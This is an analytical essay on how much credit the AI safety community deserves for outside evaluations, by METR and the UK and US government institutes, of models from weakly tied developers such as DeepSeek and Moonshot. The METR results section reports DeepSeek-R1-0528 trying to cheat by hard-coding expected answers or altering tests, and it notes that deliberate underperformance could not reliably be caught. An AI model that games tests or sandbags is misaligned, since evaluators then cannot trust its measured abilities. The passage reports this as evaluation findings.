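# How much credit the AI safety community deserves for outside tests of AI developers it has few ties with

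## Who tests models without the developer's help, and why credit is disputed

An outside test of an AI model is one run without the developer's participation. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, published three reports on such tests in 2025. The February report covered DeepSeek-V3 and the March report covered DeepSeek-R1, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The June report covered six models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR labels twelve of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, "Partnership", and the three on DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

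METR has its roots in the AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who took up AI work mainly out of concern about catastrophic risk. According to the Longterm Wiki, it began as a spin-off from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is a well-known figure in that community. DeepSeek is a weakly tied developer, meaning it has few staff, funding or working links to the community. METR produced the three reports without DeepSeek's participation. This makes it hard to estimate from them how far the community has shaped testing norms, the shared expectations that someone will run certain tests and publish the results before or soon after a model's release.

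### What METR measured

METR expresses its results as a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands and see the results, and runs it several times on every task. Models tend to succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a human expert needs time t for a task, the fitted chance that the model succeeds is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model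 works.

Many of the tasks in the DeepSeek reports concern cyberattacks, AI research or a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, so the reports are dangerous-capability tests, meaning tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* gave that model a time horizon of about 30 minutes and placed open-weight models about six months behind the best models. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* gave R1 about 35 minutes, roughly the level of the leading models of September 2024. METR found no significant evidence that either model had autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models.

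METR used a different set of tasks for the June report, and both figures fell. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as the leading models of late 2024.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | 2–11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 | 9–35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 | 14–51 |
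| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 | 13–64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | 29 | 13–58 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 39 | 18–82 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 92 | 46–169 |

The intervals are so wide that R1-0528's overlaps even with o3's, so "late 2024" is a best guess that could be off by some months. METR spent only about one working day per model on getting good performance out of it, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and its set-up could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose. METR did check for cheating, and found 15 attempts by R1-0528 in 1,048 runs. The models that cheated mostly wrote the expected answers into their code or altered the tests.

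The 2025 comparison is out of date. By September 2026 a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Half-hour time horizons are even more outdated. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The age of the 2025 numbers matters little for the question of credit, which depends on METR having been able to produce them at all.

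### How open weights let outsiders in

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the billions of numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with enough hardware can download them, and hosting companies rent out access to their own copies. METR used such copies for all three reports, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission or a contract with the company.

METR did need a suitable host. It keeps most of its tasks secret so that they do not leak into training data, so it looks for a host that does not store the data it processes. Working without the developer also made testing harder. METR discarded about 3 per cent of its R1 runs because unstable hosts caused time-outs, and poor reliability kept it from giving Qwen2.5-72B a larger budget. DeepSeek had not specified how its own hosted version of V3 handled calls to outside tools, so METR had the model write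 its commands as blocks of code instead. A contact at DeepSeek could probably have answered that question quickly. Problems like these may cause outside tests to understate what a model can do.

Open weights make outside tests easy, but testers may need only the access that any customer can buy. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on July 23 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They presumably used the version Moonshot was already selling.

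### The testers and the developers they test

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in the test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Governments can test models because of national security or trade rivalry as well as worry about catastrophe, and readers cannot tell from a published score which motive led to the test.

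Nonprofits such as METR choose which models to test, but their capacity is limited. METR warns readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. Between the Qwen report and the end of 2025, it added one more Chinese model to its log, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

Companies also test other developers' models, often with a product of their own to sell. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the security firm Semgrep tested whether GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, could find a common kind of access flaw in software. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28 per cent, and Semgrep's own product scored between 53 and 61 per cent. A firm would have a commercial reason to publish such a comparison even if nobody had ever worried about AI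 catastrophe.

Benchmark authors write a set of questions or tasks for others to run, and a developer can use it without ever meeting them. DeepSeek published its V3 model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. METR suspected that V3 might have memorised the answers from its training data, so it tested the model on paraphrased questions and on 18 that GPQA's authors had never made public. The score held up. Only METR's check was an outside test, since DeepSeek ran GPQA on its own model, but both depended on the work of GPQA's authors.

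The developers counted here as having few ties to the AI safety community are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team. That is a judgment based largely on the absence of known links. According to NIST's profile of Z.ai (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. That history includes no link to the safety community, though a short company profile would be unlikely to mention a minor one.

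xAI and Meta are harder to place. Both appear in METR's February 2025 list of companies with published frontier safety policies, documents in which a developer sets out how it will handle severe risks. Meta went further and took part, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. xAI's tie is thinner: METR thanks it for access and free usage, while METR's list of past partners in risk assessments leaves it out. These are working links, so some of the community's influence on the two companies could travel by the direct route, through its own contact with a developer. Mixing them in with DeepSeek would blur the very thing an estimator wants to isolate. It is safer to leave both out of the weakly tied group and then check whether adding them changes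 the answer.

### Where the safety community begins and ends

How much credit the community deserves depends on who belongs to it, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that there is no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. Many people in the field would accept a simple definition, work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice these people often reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The two philosophers would prefer the field to follow the simple definition. That definition is too broad for assigning credit, because almost anyone who tests a model for any fault would belong to the community, which would then account for nearly all outside testing by definition.

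Two tighter definitions of the AI safety community are more useful. The narrow one includes people and organizations that receive money from, or identify with, effective altruism and existential-risk work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or future. The broad definition includes anyone who works on catastrophic AI risk, regardless of who funds them or whom they associate with.

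Work by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues supports treating the narrow group as a single actor. They studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the shared practices through which a group produces knowledge and comes to trust it. In a seminar summary published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they argue that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now) and existential risk have merged into one community. They examined how it forms and renews itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the forums, take the career advice and carry the community's ideas into a company or ministry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers who built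 their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

Ahmed and colleagues add that members have dispersed through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures the community a continuing say in the debate about AI. This dispersal makes it possible for the community to influence a developer indirectly, through an outside tester it helped to shape. The study describes how people and ideas spread, but it does not measure what a government institute would have done had none of its staff come from the community. The researchers also did not examine neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics scholars, in enough depth to compare their influence with the community's. The study is wary in tone and appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024) introduces in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Both people who fear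 the community's power and members who would like the credit have a reason to rate its influence highly.

The choice of boundary around the community can determine how much credit it gets, regardless of the evidence. A cybersecurity specialist who joins UK AISI because she worries about large AI-run cyberattacks, but has no connection with effective altruism, falls outside the narrow boundary and inside the broad one. If she would still count had her ministry simply posted her there, the community would include people who do this work because of national-security demand, the most obvious rival explanation for outside testing. The community's estimated influence would then grow with no change in the facts. An estimate should therefore state its boundary first, and preferably give a figure for each.

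### Counterfactual impact and the puzzle

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a particular person or group. Suppose a woman drives a colleague to the station. If he could have taken a bus that arrives ten minutes later, her counterfactual impact is the ten minutes she saves him. If there was no bus and he would have missed the last train, the same drive has a larger impact because it makes his whole journey possible.

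Nobody disputes that METR ran the tests in its reports on DeepSeek, but how much credit the AI safety community deserves for them depends on what others would have done without METR. If another organisation would have published something comparable three months later, the community's contribution through METR was three months of earlier knowledge, plus whatever METR did better. If nobody would have, the contribution was the entire result. METR's reports contain no evidence about how likely each case was.

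Estimates of the community's influence on developers it has few ties with can therefore differ widely. One method counts only direct contact, such as meetings, joint projects and staff moves between the two sides. DeepSeek and its peers have little such contact with the community, so this method gives the community almost no credit and leaves out three detailed public reports on DeepSeek's models. Another method counts everything the community's alumni have had a part in. One former grantee on a government team is then enough to credit the community with the whole assessment of Kimi K3, even if ministers would have ordered it anyway.

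Suppose outsiders publish ten tests of models from a developer with weak ties to the community. Contact between the community and the developer played no part in any of them. In eight, someone from the community ran the test, wrote a benchmark for it or supplied money. In three of those eight, nobody else would have done comparable work within the year. The first method, which counts contact, credits the community with no tests, and the second, which counts participation, credits it with eight. Its counterfactual impact over that year is three tests. A patient researcher can find the first two numbers in records, but the third depends on a judgment about what would have happened if the community had never existed.

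## Deciding what counts as indirect influence

The safety community indirectly influences a developer such as DeepSeek only if three things happen. The community has to shape a tester through staff, methods or money. The tester has to run a test that it would not otherwise have run. The test then has to change what the developer, or others like it, expect to do when they release a model. Even a good test does not count as the community's influence if any of these steps is missing.

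Testing a company's model is different from influencing the company. METR's three reports were public, but DeepSeek's staff were free to ignore them. The reports would have influenced DeepSeek if, say, an engineer there had read about R1-0528's attempts to cheat and changed how the company trained its next model. To adopt a testing norm, DeepSeek would have to go further and routinely test its later models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, because it believed that customers, governments or rivals expected it to.

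A norm can also develop among testers without any change by the developers. If outsiders test every major Chinese model within weeks of its release, readers will come to expect a public score for each one, whether or not Moonshot or Z.ai changes anything. An estimator who counts this expectation will find more influence than one who counts only changes inside the companies. Both are reasonable to measure, but they need separate figures.

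### Three views of who deserves the credit

The most generous view, the participation view, gives the community credit for whatever its members, alumni and grantees do. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this view in November 2023, when he listed what effective altruism (EA) had achieved in about ten years and counted an achievement "if EA either provided the funding or did the work". Pablo (2023) shared the list on an EA forum in the post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*.

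Two of Alexander's items concern testing. He credited the movement with getting OpenAI and other large companies to work with ARC Evals, the team that became METR, and check their models for dangerous behaviour before release. He also wrote that it had "Helped the British government create its Frontier AI Taskforce", the body that later became UK AISI. That claim could be true even if ministers would have set up a similar body anyway. Alexander admitted that he was treating effective altruism and two overlapping groups, the rationalist movement and people who expect AI to end in disaster, as one, so his list fits neither the narrow nor the broad boundary exactly. One reader in Pablo's thread objected that Alexander made little attempt to compare the size of the achievements with one another or with possible harms.

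Cases in which the outcome would have happened anyway support the participation view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, though he would have shot if she had not. A plainly killed the dictator, even though he would have died either way. By the same reasoning, METR deserves credit for measuring DeepSeek's models even if another tester was ready to do it.

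Parts of the community also try to supply governments with experts. GovAI is a research group that began at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists training AI governance specialists as one of its two main tasks, because government bodies are usually short of expertise. According to GovAI's profile page *Jade Leung*, Leung helped to found the group and is now chief technology officer of UK AISI and the prime minister's adviser on AI. An organisation that sets out to staff public institutions, and succeeds, seems to deserve some credit for what those people do there.

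A stricter view is that the community deserves credit only for the difference it made to the tests. A donor has good reason to prefer this view, since crediting the community for tests that would have happened anyway may encourage her to keep paying for work that others would have funded.

Effective altruists argued about this in an online discussion in 2026. A sceptic, who admitted to knowing little about the field, suspected that AI would have developed much the same without the safety community. The sceptic thought companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box. The sceptic also doubted that the community had much to do with Australia's plans for an AI safety institute, since the government's statements mostly stressed deepfake pornography and jobs. A defender of the movement pointed to better-staffed government institutes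 and to outside evaluators such as METR. The defender conceded that some of the community's successes would have happened without it, but thought that achieving those earlier was still worth something and that others would not have happened.

Another participant complained that this reply missed the point. The defender had listed things the community helped to build, while the sceptic was asking whether those things would have existed anyway and whether they had made AI any safer. Neither side offered evidence from inside a ministry or a developer, so the exchange did not settle how much difference the community had made.

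On the strictest view, the community deserves no credit, because governments and academics act for their own reasons. The British taskforce fits this view. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, spoke of responsible development but also of economic growth and British leadership in AI. TIME reports that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, modelling it on Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that the prime minister had asked it to build a team to evaluate risks from the most advanced AI. It wanted a neutral third party to do the testing so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework", a conclusion officials could have reached about almost any powerful industry.

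The same evidence can be read differently under the broad boundary. Hogarth had published an article earlier in 2023 calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI", so he was plainly worried about catastrophe. If he belongs to the community, the community led the taskforce from the start. Otherwise, the official record contains little sign that the community played a part in the decision to create it.

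### When a cause of a cause is not a cause

The participation view assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This is often true. *Causes of causes* (Broadbent, 2010) gives the example of a player who strikes a white ball, which knocks a red ball into the pocket. The player's stroke caused the red ball to go in.

Michael McDermott's dog-bite case, from *Redundant causation* (1995), suggests that causation is not always transitive. A right-handed terrorist is about to set off a bomb when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press the button with his left hand, and that press caused the explosion, yet most people would deny that the bite caused the explosion.

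Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, writes the case as a set of equations. Let D be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it does not. Let P be 0 if the terrorist does not press the button, 1 if he presses it with his right hand and 2 if he presses it with his left. Let E be 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it does not. Then:

- P = 1 + D
- E = 1 if P is 1 or 2, and E = 0 if P is 0

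With the bite, D = 1, so P = 2 and E = 1. Without it, D = 0, so P = 1 and E is still 1. The bite makes a difference to P, and P can make a difference to E, but the bite makes no difference to E. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition.

The same equations can describe an outside test. Let C be 1 if the safety community exists and 0 if it does not. Let T be 0 if nobody tests a certain model, 1 if a tester without ties to the community does and 2 if a tester with ties does. Let R be 1 if the developer learns the result and 0 if it does not. Suppose the tester without ties would have run the test if the community did not exist. Then T = 1 + C, and R = 1 whenever T is above 0. The community changed who ran the test but not the test's result or effect, so it had no influence on the developer. If no other tester was ready, the first equation becomes T = 2 × C. T and R would then both be 0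 without the community, so all of the test's influence on the developer is due to the community.

Real tests also differ in content, which a yes-or-no value for R doesn't capture. A security firm that took METR's place might have measured the model's ability to hack but not whether it could copy itself. If so, the community changed what the developer learned, even though another tester was ready.

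The philosopher L. A. Paul's answer to cases like the dog bite helps to find such differences. As Hitchcock reports, Paul argues that causation is still transitive in these cases because the bite and the explosion involve different aspects of the button-press. The bite made the terrorist press the button with the left hand, while the bomb exploded because the terrorist pressed it at all. Hitchcock reads this as a proposal about how to use causal language. Either way, an estimator can ask which feature of a test came from the community and which feature the developer reacted to.

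Douglas Ehring's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the distinction. Jones throws potassium salts on a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts changed only the flame's colour. Similarly, a tester might borrow the community's vocabulary for a report whose measurements would have been the same without it.

In both the dog bite case and the two assassins case, the result would have happened anyway. Hitchcock distinguishes them by holding fixed what the backup actually did. If A had not fired, and B had still held back, the dictator would have lived, so A's shot was a cause of his death. No similar supposition makes the explosion depend on the dog bite. METR's work on its DeepSeek reports is like A's shot, because its own staff chose the tasks and ran the models. A grant that only affects which of two equally good applicants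 gets a job at a government institute is more like the dog bite.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes the philosopher Ned Hall's suggestion that people have two concepts of causation. One is production, in which a cause helps to bring about its effect, and the other is dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. In Hall's account, production is transitive and dependence is not. The participation view relies on production and the difference view relies on dependence, so their defenders are partly arguing about what a word means. Dependence is the relevant concept for assessing the community's counterfactual impact.

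David Lewis, who did the most to develop the counterfactual theory of causation, defended transitivity without exceptions. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), he imagined a contest in which Black makes a threatening move and Red counters it effectively and wins. Lewis concluded, with some ambivalence, that Black's move caused Red's victory. He thought people resist this conclusion partly because they confuse what happened in one case with what such moves generally lead to.

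Lewis's position has an odd result when applied to the safety community. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought it plausible that early safety work had started the race between AI developers sooner and sped it up. If so, and if the race led governments to test models, the community caused those tests partly by adding to the danger. That history might be accurate, but a funder would hardly count causing tests in this way as a success.

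The participation view also lets too many parties claim credit for the same test. Leung was OpenAI's governance lead before she joined the British government, so OpenAI could claim credit for UK AISI's tests by the same rule as GovAI, and so could the universities that taught her.

### Whether a tester's own choice cancels the credit

People who hold the no-credit view think that a government's free decision breaks the causal chain. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that the law similarly limits responsibility for remote consequences. In its account of Regina v. Faulkner, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match aboard a ship sets fire to a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurers lose heavily and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The law does not hold whoever lit the match responsible for the executive's death, because it is too remote.

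*Graded Causation and Defaults* takes up the legal philosopher Michael Moore's argument that causation comes in degrees and can weaken along a chain. In the paper's version, an event is less of a cause when it needs a greater number of unusual conditions to produce the effect. The match needs many such conditions to lead to a suicide, more than the insurers' loss does.

By that standard, a person's free choice does not automatically cancel the credit due to those who influenced them earlier. If a ministry asks specialists how to test a model for deceptive behaviour and then uses their method, the specialists can still get credit, since people who ask for advice often take it. A community workshop deserves much less credit for a testing team's results if a student attended it, lost interest, joined the civil service years later and happened to land on that team.

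A free choice may also explain only part of the result. If a town council decides for its own reasons to build a library, the architect doesn't deserve credit for the town having one, though she does for the layout if another architect would have drawn a different one. Similarly, British ministers may have created the taskforce for their own reasons and left outside specialists to influence what it tested.

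The taskforce's choice of partners is some evidence of the safety community's indirect influence. OpenMined, one of the eleven partners, lists the others and writes that the taskforce began with a single frontier AI researcher, so it presumably needed outside help. Four of the eleven have clear roots in the safety community: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. The list also includes RAND, the security firm Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Governments could call on cybersecurity and biosecurity experts long before the safety community took an interest in testing, so the community's influence is more likely to show in tests for deception or autonomous action, though a list of partners doesn't show who designed which test.

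A tester who freely chooses to run a test is responsible for it. *Causation As Influence* discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who wants Jones to act in a certain way and will take control of his brain if he seems likely to do otherwise. Jones does what she wants without any interference. He is responsible for what he did, even though the outcome would have been the same whatever he had been inclined to do. UK AISI's staff are likewise responsible for the tests they choose to run, but we can't infer from this how different the tests would have been without the community.

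### Attribution and contribution

Policy evaluators face the same difficulty when they assess aid or education programmes. To determine attribution, they must work out how much of an observed result is due to the programme and how much to other factors. The cleanest way to do this is an experiment in which some people receive the programme and others do not, but no such experiment can be run on the safety community's influence over the past decade. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) proposes a method for testing whether a programme contributed to a result when an experiment is impractical.

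BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes Mayne's six steps. Evaluators state the cause-and-effect question, then write a theory of change, which explains step by step how the programme is supposed to produce the result. They gather the existing evidence, assemble it into a "contribution story" and look for weak points. They then seek more evidence on those points and revise the story, repeating the process if necessary.

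On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010) quotes Mayne on what the evidence must show: the theory of change is reasonable, the programme carried out its activities, and the expected results followed. Evaluators must also examine other influences that could explain those results. For the safety community, the theory of change is the three-step path from shaping a tester to changing a developer's expectations. The defender in the 2026 discussion offered evidence about the first step but little about the other two.

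*Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defines a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result. METR's tests of DeepSeek needed published weights, a suitable hosting company, a set of tasks, skilled staff and money. Without the tasks, the other factors would not have been enough, so whoever wrote the tasks contributed to the tests, even if CAISI had everything it needed to run such tests itself. A contribution can therefore be real even when its counterfactual impact is zero, just as A killed the dictator although B would otherwise have done so.

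Other parties also contributed, including DeepSeek, which published the weights. The *Contribution analysis briefing* from TASO, a British charity that evaluates higher education programmes, likewise treats several factors as jointly responsible for an outcome. Contribution analysis does not by itself give each factor a share, so an estimator needs a further rule, such as the Shapley value, to divide the credit.

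Mayne's method is stricter than the participation view, because an evaluator has to find evidence for every step and consider rival explanations. It is looser than the difference view, because a factor only has to be a necessary part of the package that actually produced the result. Alexander's claim about the British taskforce is a contribution claim, and the list of partners gives some support to the related claim that the community contributed to the taskforce's early work. Neither claim is an estimate of how many tests would be missing if the community had never existed.

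### Three conditions for indirect credit

Estimating the community's influence on developers it has few ties with requires a rule that covers the whole path from community to developer. One workable rule is to give the community indirect credit only when a test meets all three of these conditions.

| Condition | What has to be true | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Without the community, nobody would have run a comparable test at about the same time | A plan, budget or contract shows that an unconnected tester was about to run one, or such a tester published one within weeks |
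| Carried content | The developer reacted to something in the test that came from the community | The tester's methods stayed the same after the community's people or money arrived, or the developer reacted to a finding that others had also published |
| Contact with the developer | The result reached the developer or its peers and changed what they expect to do | The developer changed its practice before the test came out, or changed it because of a law or a customer's demand |

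Often a test would have happened without the AI safety community's influence, but later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett held that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Likewise, if the community brings a test forward, it deserves credit only for the time gained, though an early result may matter a great deal if the developer releases its next model in the meantime.

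A developer may also be influenced by only part of a report. Suppose a community-funded report contains a hacking score and a measure of autonomy, and a security firm has already published a similar hacking score. If the developer responds by tightening its defences against hackers, the community's part in the report probably made little difference. The community has a much stronger claim to credit if the developer starts measuring autonomy.

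Contact here means that the result reached the developer. It doesn't require a meeting or a working relationship, which would belong to the direct route. Contact is also the condition for which a developer's silence is hardest to interpret. A company that publishes little about its own testing may have changed its practice without telling anyone, so a lack of public response should lower an estimate of influence, but not to zero.

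The rule can remove much of the community's credit. In the invented example of ten outside tests, the community gets credit for eight under the participation view and three under the difference view. Suppose the developer ignored one of those three tests and reacted to the other two. In one of those two cases, it reacted only to a hacking score that a security firm had also published. The community then gets credit for influencing the developer through only one test.

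## Tracing the organisations: founders, staff and core funding

To judge whether a test would have happened without the safety community, an estimator first needs to trace the lineage of the organisation that ran it, meaning its documented descent from earlier people, methods or money. Founders, staff and funders are a good place to start, because press releases, staff pages and donor lists record them.

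*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties that connect AI companies and effective-altruist charities to the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown University research centre with effective-altruist funding and at the effective-altruist donor Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman counts all of these as ties, which suits his purpose because he wants to know whether evaluators are independent of the industry. He says the map is far from exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it.

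An estimate of the safety community's influence needs to count only ties to that community. Guidelight has one through Hedley's time at Longview, but his time at OpenAI connects it only to a company. A map that draws both ties the same way can't show how many of a tester's ties are to the community.

### How to code an organisation

Coding means sorting people and funders into categories by a written rule, so that a second researcher can repeat the work and get the same answer. For a tester's lineage, five steps are enough:

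1. Choose a date, and use only people and money in place on that date.
2. List the founders, the technical leads and the core funders.
3. Write down what each person did before joining and what each funder mainly pays for, with the source for each entry.
4. Decide whether that record puts the person or funder inside the narrow boundary (effective altruism and existential-risk work), inside only the broad one (anyone who works on catastrophic AI risk), or outside both.
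5. Mark everyone else "unknown", and report the count as a range.

The third step is based on people's earlier jobs because, if current jobs counted, everyone METR hired would be part of the community, and the community's share of METR's staff would always be 100 per cent.

The low end of the range in the last step counts only the people with a documented tie, and the high end adds everyone whose ties are unknown. A wide range means that some careers still need to be looked up. Dropping the unknowns, or treating them as outsiders, would give a precise percentage that the evidence doesn't support.

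It often helps to code an organisation twice, once as it was at its founding and once as it was when a model came out. The people there at the founding probably set its direction, but those there at the release chose and ran the test.

### METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. ARC Evals said on its old home page that Beth Barnes ran the project and that Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised it. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective-altruist causes now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had given ARC more than $260,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*.

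All three people fall inside the narrow boundary. Barnes presented the project at an effective altruism conference in early 2023 as a way to reduce existential risk from AI. She said somebody should have the job of checking whether a model could cause such a catastrophe, and that her team was trying to take it on. The team chose to measure "autonomous replication", meaning a model's ability to keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and make more copies of itself. METR's 2025 reports on DeepSeek still included tasks of this kind.

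ARC Evals described itself as largely separate from ARC's other work, so a coder shouldn't assume that Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC paid for testing. The project became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023.

Emma Abele joined as chief of staff in March 2023 and took over as executive director in April 2024, when Barnes became head of research. METR's *Emma Abele* gives her earlier background as fluid mechanics and "education of large-scale societal challenges". That phrase could mean ordinary teaching or effective altruism outreach, so the right code on this evidence is "unknown".

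METR has received substantial funding from outside the community its founders came from. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced in October about $17 million for METR, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. METR describes the grant as its first funding on an institutional scale. The Audacious Project pools money from large donors such as the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. It supported Argentine forensic anthropologists and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation the same year, so it is a general charity outside both boundaries. All three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen came out in the nine months after the announcement, so money from outside the community may have paid for much of that work.

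METR's other listed donors vary in their ties to the community. Longview Philanthropy, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have clear links to effective altruism or existential-risk work. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation support many unrelated causes, and UK AISI is part of a government. The list gives no amounts, so a coder can count the donors but can't work out what share of the budget came from the community. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives more detail in *Funders*, which lists the size and month of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

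METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses what it calls significant free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models. Its rule on individual donors has become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a fundraising post apparently from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any donation made or directed by employees of a frontier AI company. METR's refusal of company money makes it less likely that the DeepSeek reports exist because an American developer paid to have its Chinese competitors tested.

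### UK AISI

The UK government created and funded the British institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the prime minister and the technology secretary announced the taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and turned it into a permanent institute that November. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

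When Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023, the technology department had only one researcher working on the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce had a director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, earlier, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Its research director, Yarin Gal, led a machine-learning group at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), helped to plan the research. The other researchers included people with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft and at three safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

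The taskforce's advisory board was just as mixed. Christiano sat on it with three national-security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The other three members were a senior family doctor, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Matt Clifford, who had helped to design the taskforce. The taskforce did not publish what each adviser contributed, so a seat on the board is weak evidence of influence.

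The team then changed quickly. Jade Leung, from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, joined in October. In February, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) announced two more research directors, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. It also said that Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy, and that the institute would find other ways to work with Chowdhury. The institute had 23 technical researchers by then and, according to AISI, more than 30 a few months later.

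Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he worried safety research was too slow compared with progress in AI. He also thought he could do more good at the institute than on a company's safety team, because even fewer senior researchers worked on the technical side of policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. His stated motives place him inside the broad boundary, but he doesn't say there whether he identifies with effective altruism.

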